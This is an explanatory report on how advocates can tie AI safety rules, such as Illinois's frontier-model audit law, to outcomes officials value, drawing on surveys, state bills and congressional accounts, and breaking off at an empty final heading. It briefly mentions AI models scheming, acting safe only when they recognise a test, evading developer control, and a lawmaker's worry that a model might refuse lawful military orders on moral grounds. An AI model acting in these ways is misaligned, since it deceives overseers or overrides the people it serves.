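# Communicating AI safety risks to government officials: linking proposed rules to outcomes that policymakers already value

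## What does it mean to link an AI safety rule to something officials already value?

AI safety rules are laws and regulations meant to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Most current proposals concern the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules might require a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, report accidents or let outsiders check its work. People who campaign for these rules have to persuade officials, meaning elected lawmakers, ministers, regulators and the staff who help them decide.

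Persuading officials to support AI safety rules is hard, partly because the measures are technical and partly because a measure that works leaves little to see. An official who votes for better testing of AI models can point, at best, to a disaster that did not happen. Advocates therefore often link a rule to something the official already values by arguing that it serves, for example, the safety of citizens, national security or the strength of the economy.

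Advocates disagree about how much to rely on such links. Some lead with familiar concerns, while others think they should tell officials plainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One such catastrophe is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

### Officials and their time

The United States Congress is the best documented case of how little time an official has for any one issue. The law limits a member of the House of Representatives to 18 permanent full-time employees. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports an average of 15 per office, about eight of them in Washington and the rest in the member's district. *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (Brudnick, 2025) puts the staff component of each member's 2025 allowance at $1,434,751, or roughly $96,000 per person in an office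 of 15. Using House payroll data, *When Interns Become Infrastructure* (Awan) found that nearly one in five people in a congressional office on any given day is a paid intern, while core entry-level jobs fell by about 16% between 2016 and 2025.

These few people deal with hundreds of legislative issues and about 25,000 messages from constituents a year, or around 100 every working day, according to Roll Call's *Survey Details Challenges, Upsides for Capitol Hill Staff* (2012). The figure is old, but staffing numbers since then give no reason to think the load has eased. A typical legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas in a day, and the average stay on Capitol Hill is 3.1 years, according to LegBranch, a website about Congress. In Goldschmidt's (2024) survey of senior staff, *State of the Congress 2024*, 81% of those with an opinion said the demands of the job overwhelmed them,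 though the percentage is rough because only 138 of some 2,700 invited staffers answered. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, which Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reproduces, only 6% of senior staff were very satisfied that members have enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy.

An AI bill is one of hundreds of matters before a congressional office, and the member may never read it. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman who takes pride in reading every bill himself, told WORLD in *The Capitol Hill staff squeeze* that colleagues more often leave the reading and drafting to staff. Those staff are short of technical help. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, reports that a fellowship programme for scientists had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Wagstaff, a computer scientist who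 advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, tells experts to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it in person. This advice comes from one person's experience in one Senate office, but it fits the workload. The link between a safety rule and something officials value must therefore still be clear after it has been cut down to a page and a generalist has explained it to a busy member.

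State legislatures write far more AI law than Congress does. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws the year before. Many of these legislatures have few staff. NCSL's *Full and Part Time Legislatures* gives an average of about 1,250 staff for full-time legislatures and about 160 for part-time ones, a group that includes Wyoming and Montana. Of the 31 year-round legislative staffers in Oregon who answered an informal survey, 68% called their workload between sessions manageable, but with some tasks ignored. Oregon Legislature's *Staff Survey* (2025), which reports these answers, openly argues for a bigger budget.

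In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministers and their civil servants prepare most of the bills that pass, so an advocate's first reader is often a civil servant. Agencies usually get involved after a law has passed, when they write the detailed rules, receive the reports and decide how strictly to enforce it.

### What the rules would require

Five measures recur in proposals.

- Capability testing means trying to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that tests in earnest decides beforehand what result would be too dangerous, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the model reaches it.
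- An independent audit is a check of a developer's safety practices by a body the developer does not control. The auditor reads internal documents, compares what the company did with what it promised or what the law demands, and writes a report.
- Incident reporting is a duty to tell the government, within a fixed time, that something has gone seriously wrong. It gives officials a chance to respond, and over the years a record of how AI systems fail.
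- Securing weights means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model from theft and tampering. Whoever copies the weights can run the model and strip out the developer's safeguards.
- Means of shutdown are the technical controls and procedures with which a developer can stop a running model quickly. They matter most in a loss of control, when the model itself may be working around its operators.

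### The chain from rule to outcome

Written out in full, a link has this form:

rule → change in what developers do → lower risk → outcome that officials value

Some rules have a direct link to an outcome officials value, with only one visible step between the two. A ban on AI-made sexual images of children, for example, forbids the very thing an official wants gone. If the police enforce it, fewer such images circulate, and people can follow that argument without knowing how an image model works. An official may still doubt that the police will catch anyone, even though the purpose of the ban is clear.

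A duty to report test results, by contrast, has an indirect link to citizens' safety. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish how its model did on tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. The report makes citizens safer only if several things happen. The company must test more carefully because outsiders will read the results, and a bad result must lead it to add safeguards or delay the release. The safeguards must hold against someone trying to get around them, and that person must have no equally good model to turn to. Any of these steps could fail or be doubted, and each one adds to the doubt about whether the rule will make citizens safer.

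Recent lawmaking fits the idea that direct links persuade officials more easily. Wagstaff's list of federal AI legislation shows no AI regulation from the 2023–2024 Congress. The next Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether authentic or computer-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 and turned from broad frameworks to narrower rules on particular products and uses. But narrow rules are also easier to draft and give fewer companies a reason to object, so we can't tell from this pattern alone how much the direct links helped.

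The directness of the argument linking a rule to something officials value is a poor guide to how much good the rule does. A rule that needs a five-step argument may prevent far more harm than one that needs a single step, though it will take longer to explain.

### The audit example

A rule requiring independent audits of frontier developers is a good test case because its link to what officials value is indirect and lawmakers have recently passed one. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such audits every year, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. California's governor later signed two bills, one on how outside organisations may verify AI systems and one creating a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A proposal for mandatory outside reviews is also before Congress, and CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require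 independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed it.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text as it stood before final passage, is an example of such a rule. Its audit requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model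 evading its developer's or user's control.

From 2028, each of these companies must hire an outside auditor once a year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may pay the auditor only if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the same text, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

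Advocates could tie this rule to each of the three familiar outcomes:

- Citizens' safety: a company that expects an outside check is likelier to carry out the precautions it has promised, so its models are less likely to help someone kill people or cripple a hospital.
- National security: the auditor examines how the company guards its model weights, which makes it harder for a hostile state to steal them.
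- Competitiveness: customers buy more readily from a company whose safety claims an outsider has checked, so audited developers gain sales at home and abroad.

Daniel Didech, the state representative who sponsored the bill, used the first of these. According to the Daily Herald, he compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, for which governments built safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe". The bill gives the second some support, since the framework that the auditor checks must cover the security of unreleased weights. The third relies on an analogy with company accounts. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but the comparison doesn't show that AI customers would reward an audit as investors do.

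All three depend on the same early step, that the audit changes what developers do, and the rule is weak there. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit confirms that companies comply with their own standards. A company with a lax framework could follow it to the letter and pass. Auditors also can't simply measure whether a model is safe. Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know remain notoriously hard to build. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the systems are changing faster than the auditors' methods. The rule can support an advocate's claim that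 audits make it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed, but not the claim that audits make AI safe.

### Frames, co-benefits and salience

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. An advocate can present the audit rule in a safety, security or economic frame without changing the bill. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 US federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 to see which frames the government used. The documents often mentioned ethics in general statements, but the events and statistics they cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, as were most of their concrete proposals.

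When ethical concerns did lead to proposals, the proposals were often what Schiff calls hybrid. For instance, the documents recommended trustworthy AI because it would get more consumers to adopt the technology. This links safety to something officials already value, but it has a drawback. Officials who accept a safety measure for the sake of adoption have a reason to keep only as much of it as adoption needs. The documents predate today's frontier models, so they are better evidence of how officials handle concerns framed in terms of other goals than of what officials now think.

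A co-benefit is a real benefit of a rule other than the one its advocates mainly seek. A frame, by contrast, can claim a benefit that the rule doesn't have. For example, a brief that opens with national security is misleading if the audit it proposes never examines the security of model weights. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone makes the whole approach conditional on policies "genuinely" serving the other goal, and says advocates should not promote safety policies under false pretences. One of her examples is government capacity to monitor AI development, which helps safety and also helps a ministry for innovation spot useful technology early. Another is preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which governments have reason to do whatever they believe about more extreme risks.

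Salience is how much weight an issue has when people vote or officials set priorities, regardless of which side they take. A lawmaker may agree that frontier developers need auditing and still do nothing, because no constituent has asked for it and forty have called about a closed hospital. Since the lawmaker already agrees, more arguments for audits won't help, but linking audits to an issue that is already salient might.

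### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the standard account of how an issue gets government attention. In Schiff's summary, three partly independent streams run through government. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that demands action, because of a striking event, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone wants them. Most of these ideas are dropped, and those that survive are feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must adopt them. The political stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and who is in power.

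A policy window is the short period in which the three streams can meet. They seldom meet without the help of what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their effort in a proposal. These people join the streams by telling politicians who are ready to act that their proposal solves the problem of the moment.

Illinois fits the scheme fairly well. The audit requirement was new, but the rest of the bill built on laws in California and New York, so lawmakers had working precedents. In the political stream, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the bill would bind, supported it, and it passed with broad bipartisan backing.

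Political interest in AI safety can also fade. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, who quotes him, advises advocates to draft regulation now that no government would pass today, so that it is ready when an incident or a startling new capability revives interest. Such an event can also make a rule easier to link to something officials value, because advocates have less to prove. Before a serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid, an advocate for audits has to argue that such attacks are possible, that weak safeguards make them likelier and that audits would strengthen the safeguards. After one, officials know that such attacks are possible, and the advocate has to argue only the other two points.

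## What do officials care about when they deal with AI?

Most American officials surveyed about AI want more regulation of it, regardless of party. They agree much less about how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them, and they worry about harms ranging from fake pornography to lost jobs to war. The evidence on their priorities is patchy. The most detailed survey predates ChatGPT by most of a year, newer polls include only a question or two each, and nearly all the evidence is American.

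### State legislators before ChatGPT

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment. Only 129 offices answered, or about 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Legislators who answer questions about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. With only about 43 Democrats in the sample, a figure for that party could be off by more than ten percentage points by chance.

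With those cautions, the answers show wide agreement that AI needs attention. About 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Legislators also had to choose between calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern and saying that they would not be too difficult to address, given the tremendous benefits. Seventy-three percent called them a major concern, including 70% of Republicans.

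Neither question mentioned what a rule would cost or who would have to follow it, and support was lower for specific laws. A privacy law was the most popular, with 64% support. A law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products came second, with 45% and no gap between the parties. Of the proposals, it is the closest to what frontier safety rules require of developers.

Democrats and Republicans split over the role of government. Formal regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Support for building up the government's AI capacity and expertise was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. That gap matters for frontier rules because government staff must read the incident reports and judge the quality of audits. A legislator may want dangerous models tested but be reluctant to fund the office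 that reviews the tests.

Democrats and Republicans also differed on which uses of AI looked dangerous. 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, and the gap over autonomous weapons was just as wide. The parties gave nearly the same answers about self-driving cars and the systems that recommend posts and videos. They differed again over whom to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academics second among seven groups on ethical and social questions. Advocates who bring a university researcher may therefore get a hearing from both parties.

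### Four state bills

Surveys show what legislators think when their answers have no consequences. To see how legislators behave, Jacobson and colleagues also studied the votes, testimony and floor debates on four AI bills that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

Idaho's 2019 bill covered pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, wanted the tools to be open to public inspection and shown to be free of bias. Supporters told the House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. One legislator denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers objected that the bail system was already unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay reform over "a theoretical potential problem". It was also unclear how anyone would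 prove a tool free of bias.

The supporters then changed their argument. Chaney said the main problem was that nobody could tell how heavily the software weighted each factor. After the bill narrowly cleared committee, legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to make the documents public, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

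Two other things helped. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, took part in drafting the bill and testified for it. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had their own reason to want the software regulated. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. They may not have believed that algorithms could be racist, but they knew that the state's use of software had already led to a lawsuit.

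Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the circle of committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts who have dealt with an established subject, such as criminal justice or insurance, for years and have long-standing disputes about it. Because AI is new and touches many subjects, advocates have some choice about which subsystem to bring a proposal to, and they can look for one where the parties haven't yet taken sides. Chaney's supporters moved their bill away from the old fight over race and criminal justice and towards the government's use of technology, on which Idaho's Republicans had no fixed position. Unlike reframing alone, subsystem shopping can also change who argues about a bill.

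The other cases also fit the idea, though less neatly. In 2019, Illinois passed a bill with support from both parties that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican spoke in favor of it. In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discriminatory algorithms in insurance set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and passed on a party-line vote. Some Republicans voted for a Colorado bill the next year, although it was arguably stricter, since it temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition. Six academics supported that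 bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Because it covered schools as well as policing, it also stayed out of the usual argument about crime.

These four cases can't show which factor mattered, because the subject, the witnesses, the strictness of the rule and the state's politics all varied together. All four bills also became law, so the comparison leaves out any that failed because of party conflict. But the Idaho case does show that supporters can lose protections when they adopt a more acceptable argument. They gained every vote but lost the requirement meant to address bias. In Illinois, a Democrat named Flowers warned that merely notifying applicants might give employers cover to use AI without doing anything about discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that Republicans sometimes accept a light rule to fend off a heavier one, while Democrats accept it as a first step, in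 which case the agreement lasts only until someone proposes the next step.

Votes from more states show a milder version of the same party divide. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, analysed 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. On consumer protection bills, they estimated the chance of a yes vote at 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. Even the Republican figure is high because most bills that reach a final vote pass. On the remaining bills, which mostly promoted economic development, they found no clear party difference. AI votes were at first less partisan than the average vote, but by 2022 they were more partisan, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics.

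Parinandi and colleagues also found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They attribute this to lawmakers' fear of seeming indifferent to people's jobs. This is a guess about motives, and it rests on a small number of laws, but it suggests that the economy affects when legislators are willing to act on AI.

### What governments put in writing

Official documents show how priorities rank in a way that surveys don't, because their writers have to decide how much space to give each topic. Of the 63 federal strategy documents that Schiff studied, 59 mentioned innovation and 57 mentioned ethics. But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 of them, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The most common problem raised in them was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking hardly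 appeared.

One of Schiff's explanations is that agencies seem to interpret broad ethical aims through the job they already have. The federal road safety agency is comfortable handling the safety of self-driving cars, but it isn't used to dealing with inequality and lacks the powers to do so. Some military and intelligence bodies wrote about ethics more seriously than most, perhaps because they already worry about civilian casualties and about whether operators can trust a weapon. This is useful to advocates because an official in such a body may value a safety measure that falls within the agency's work without sharing any general concern about AI. The explanation is tentative, and Schiff did all the coding himself.

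State governments show a similar balance. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of them had published reports between 2020 and 2025. Fifteen reports cited responsible governance as a reason for the committee's work, 11 cited economic growth and 10 cited better government services. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, and found that benefits received more depth overall. No report mentioned a risk for agriculture.

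The reports mostly raised familiar risks. Eleven of the 18 raised unfair discrimination, nine a lack of transparency and eight the leaking of private information. Only about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with people's, while 48% of the academic works used for comparison did. Migineishvili and colleagues drew those works from a catalogue of AI risks, so one would expect them to list more dangers than a state committee does. Even so, an advocate who opened with loss of control would have been raising a risk that none of these committees had included in its report.

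Part of the reason may be who the committees heard from. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. State governments also run schools, police forces and benefit offices, and they worry about how AI affects that work. The bills show similar concerns. In the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, the most common theme was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, add children and existing legal rights to the subjects that accounted for most state efforts.

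### Does public concern set the agenda?

Officials might take up whatever their voters are talking about, in which case advocates could focus on the public instead. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this with about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 22% more tweets about AI than average. For tweets about innovation and the economy, the increase was about 20%. Schiff found no statistically significant relationship for tweets about ethics or about competition with other countries.

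This evidence that officials ignore the public's ethical worries is weaker than it may seem. Congress posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. People who use the hashtag also don't represent voters as a whole, and Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since some outside event could have set both groups talking. Over the same three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half. Members were becoming more interested in the subject, but public tweets don't seem to have driven that interest.

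### From Bletchley to Paris

National leaders' stated priorities have changed faster than legislators'. In June 2023, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of British members of Parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Five months later, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". President Biden had just issued an executive order directing federal agencies to oversee how companies develop AI.

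President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University saw this as a shift from a broad concern with safety towards national security and free-market innovation. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President Vance spoke of AI opportunity instead of safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and both later renamed their AI safety institutes. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, whose three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

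The plan still included safety work. It called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and for research into how to understand and control AI systems. A safety advocate in 2023 would have asked for the same measures, but in the plan they served the aim of staying ahead of rivals.

American officials do not all share the White House's priorities. The Trump administration wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and Congress rejected it despite Republican majorities in both houses. The change of tone after Bletchley is due in large part to a change of president, and another election could reverse it.

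### Congress in 2026

On April 16, 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story that Rep. Dave Min's office reposted, records what each of them raised:

- James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots.
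- William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether it should be illegal to make AI pornography of real people.
- John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, worried that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral.
- Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran and to the energy the technology consumes.
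- Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms.
- Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on constituents. Many members also worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company had limited who could use it.

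A brief on frontier audits would need to make a different argument to each of these members. Walkinshaw might respond to the protection of sensitive data, and Burlison would want to hear that audits won't drive companies away. McGuire fears that models will have too many ethical constraints, which conflicts with some safety arguments. Crane had already reached the question of catastrophic risk on his own, so an advocate who offered him a milder concern would not be addressing his question. His party and military background would not have been enough to predict his concern. The roundtable was one meeting of members who had chosen to spend time on AI, so it shows the range of worries in Congress better than how common each one is.

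Other offices have no particular worry about AI yet. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, as saying that staffers come to him with only the instruction "my boss wants to do something on AI". An adviser doesn't need to talk such an office out of another priority, and the first one to offer a clear proposal may determine what the office does.

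Several polls from 2026 help show how far the older findings still hold. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) draws on a survey, taken between February and April, of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and what the consultancy calls key opinion formers. In the survey, 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies and 27% for healthcare costs. The question was only about regulation, so the result doesn't show that respondents care more about AI than about healthcare costs. They are also getting to know AI as users, with 27% saying it informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

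The party pattern from 2021–22 has also held up. Aides in both parties want AI regulated, but Republicans are less sure that government should do it. In an undated poll of congressional aides, which HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports without a sample size, 96% of those in Democratic offices and 77% of those in Republican offices looked to government rather than private industry to regulate AI. The gap looks wider among candidates. Penta Group used an AI-enabled model to score 161 candidates in the June primaries from −100 (favoring the most regulation) to +100 (favoring the least). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. But candidates speak to primary voters and may govern differently.

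Congressional aides are less partisan about whether the federal government alone should regulate AI, a question that divides Congress from the White House. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% want a combination of federal and state rules. HillFaith reports that only 37% want federal regulation alone, the approach President Trump favours.

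The older survey is less useful for learning which dangers officials now have in mind. Its questions were about police software, self-driving cars and automated jobs, and AI models in 2021 could not hack into a bank. The newer polls don't show what officials fear, because their questions are about whether officials want regulation and who should do it.

Officials can also want AI regulation without expecting it to pass. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 43% thought it was likely to pass protections for children online. An earlier, undated edition asked about AI regulation more broadly, and 13% thought it was likely to pass within the year.

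## How can a technical rule be tied to citizens' safety and wellbeing?

Governments have long protected people from dangerous products, and few officials would dispute that this is part of their job. An advocate who can present a frontier model as another dangerous product doesn't have to persuade them to adopt a new goal. Citizens' safety is therefore usually the most direct link between a proposed rule and something officials already value, though how direct it is depends on the rule and the harm.

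### The product-safety argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies in high-risk industries must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.
2. Advanced AI is a high-risk industry.
3. AI companies should therefore have to show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the campaign group ControlAI compares AI rules to existing standards for bridges, medicines and aircraft when it briefs British parliamentarians. Few politicians want to argue for less testing of aircraft, so an opponent would do better to object that AI is too unlike these industries than to call their standards excessive.

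Before a bridge opens, its engineers must show that it can bear several times the heaviest load they expect. They can show this because they know what traffic weighs, how steel and concrete fail, and why earlier bridges collapsed. A drug company tests a new medicine in phases and can then report how many patients improved and how many had each side effect. Aircraft manufacturers stress-test their components, a regulator certifies the plane, and accident records show how often planes crash.

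Nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. There have been too few serious accidents to calculate a failure rate. People use models for tasks the developer never thought of, and some users, unlike the traffic on a bridge, deliberately try to get around the safeguards. A model might also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. García Martínez recommends telling parliamentarians about a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found frontier models capable of scheming, or working towards a goal while hiding it. The finding supports the argument that AI is dangerous, but it also makes it harder to say what would prove a model safe.

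The second premise therefore has to support both the claim that AI is as dangerous as the other industries and the claim that a developer could show a model to be safe. AI could be that dangerous even if developers had no way to show that a model is safe.

Advocates can answer that weak test methods are a reason for caution, since no city would open a bridge if engineers couldn't work out how much it could carry. This works for products that people already know to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a product is dangerous. Nobody demands proof that a new spreadsheet program is safe, although no test covers every way it could go wrong. An official who doubts that AI is dangerous will first want evidence that it is.

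An official who accepts the danger may still find the answer demanding. Applied strictly, it would keep every new frontier model off the market until someone invented adequate tests, and people would lose any benefits those models might have brought. Drug regulators use a milder standard, approving drugs with serious side effects when the evidence shows that the benefits are larger.

The bridge analogy also supports requiring approval before release, as with a new drug or plane, which is a different rule from the one Illinois passed. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework and cannot block a model's release, which is closer to inspecting an airline's maintenance records. These audits are worth having, but an official who voted for them because of the bridge analogy might wrongly believe that someone had certified the models as safe.

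### Four harms and one audit rule

Whether audits would make people safer depends on which harm the official has in mind. Under the Illinois law, the auditor looks at how a company manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of deaths, injuries or damage above a high threshold.

An audit requirement for AI developers is most easily tied to citizens' safety through the risk of an attack that cuts off a city's power or shuts down a network of hospitals. A company that expects an audit has more reason to keep up the safeguards it has promised, such as training its model to refuse to write attack code and closing the accounts of people who keep asking for it. Attackers then get less help. The same safeguards would also hinder an attack on one small hospital, even though such an attack would probably fall below the law's threshold. But an attacker can still turn to a developer too small for the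 law to cover, or download a model and strip out its safeguards. Audits also don't improve a hospital's own defences, and spending the same money on those might prevent more attacks. An advocate can fairly claim that audits would make such attacks somewhat less likely.

Fraud is a much poorer fit. A scammer who imitates a grandchild's voice on the phone harms one family at a time and doesn't need a frontier model. A framework for catastrophic risk doesn't need to cover such crimes, so the auditor has nothing to check.

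The audit also doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, so the developer could pass every year while this went on. A legislature that wanted child-safety measures audited too would have to write that into the law.

Audits won't prevent job losses, because most safety rules address models that fail or that people misuse, and job losses come largely from models that work. A model that does well in an audit may even replace more workers than one that does badly, because employers can rely on it.

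### Children and jobs as entry points

Advocates may still be tempted to start with children or jobs, because concern about both is widespread. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, nationally and in six states, for the Institute for Family Studies. About 80% of the national sample wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harms to children. The institute campaigns against broad preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws, but Toscano and Stone write that they worded the questions as neutrally as they could.

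*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 state laws related to AI from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 contained rules specifically for the companies that develop AI or the organisations that use it. Ten laws in eight states dealt with chatbots. Lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots had made the subject urgent. Some laws hold developers liable if they lack procedures to keep companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm.

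These laws are directly linked to citizens' safety and may well save lives, but they don't address catastrophic risk. A procedure for recognising a suicidal user doesn't stop the same model from helping someone make a biological weapon, or stop a thief from copying its weights. Legislators who have passed a chatbot law may even feel that they have dealt with AI for the year. To check whether a child-safety bill also addresses catastrophic risk, an advocate can ask what it would require of a developer whose products no child ever used. If it would require nothing, the bill's popularity doesn't help reduce that risk.

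A few consumer laws would pass this check. Hayden reports that in Utah and California, a company can't escape liability for harm to consumers by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The same principle would matter if people lost control of an AI, although the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what a company could pay.

Toscano and Stone's results also suggest that advocates may not need to start with children. When the survey described particular harms, 70% of voters wanted to hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. The same share wanted liability if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant. Far fewer, 43%, wanted liability for incorrect study help. Voters seem to take catastrophic harms as seriously as harm to a child once someone describes them concretely. But Toscano and Stone asked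 voters to suppose that the harm had already happened, while an advocate for prevention has to persuade officials that it could happen.

Many people also expect AI to lead to job losses. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll conducted in March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Daniel Stone's *UK AI Compass* (2026), a Diffusion survey of 2,911 UK adults, found that 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 10% expected it to create them. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Toscano and Stone found that 27% of American voters were fairly or very worried about losing their job to AI within two years, while 47% were not worried at all.

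This worry leads mostly to labour-market policies. In the same survey, 76% wanted a federal law requiring employers to report when AI had caused a layoff. Officials would learn something useful about the economy from those reports, but not whether a model is dangerous. People who want to slow AI development altogether have a better claim to workers' support, because a slower pace would give workers more time to adapt.

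### What polls find about AI rules

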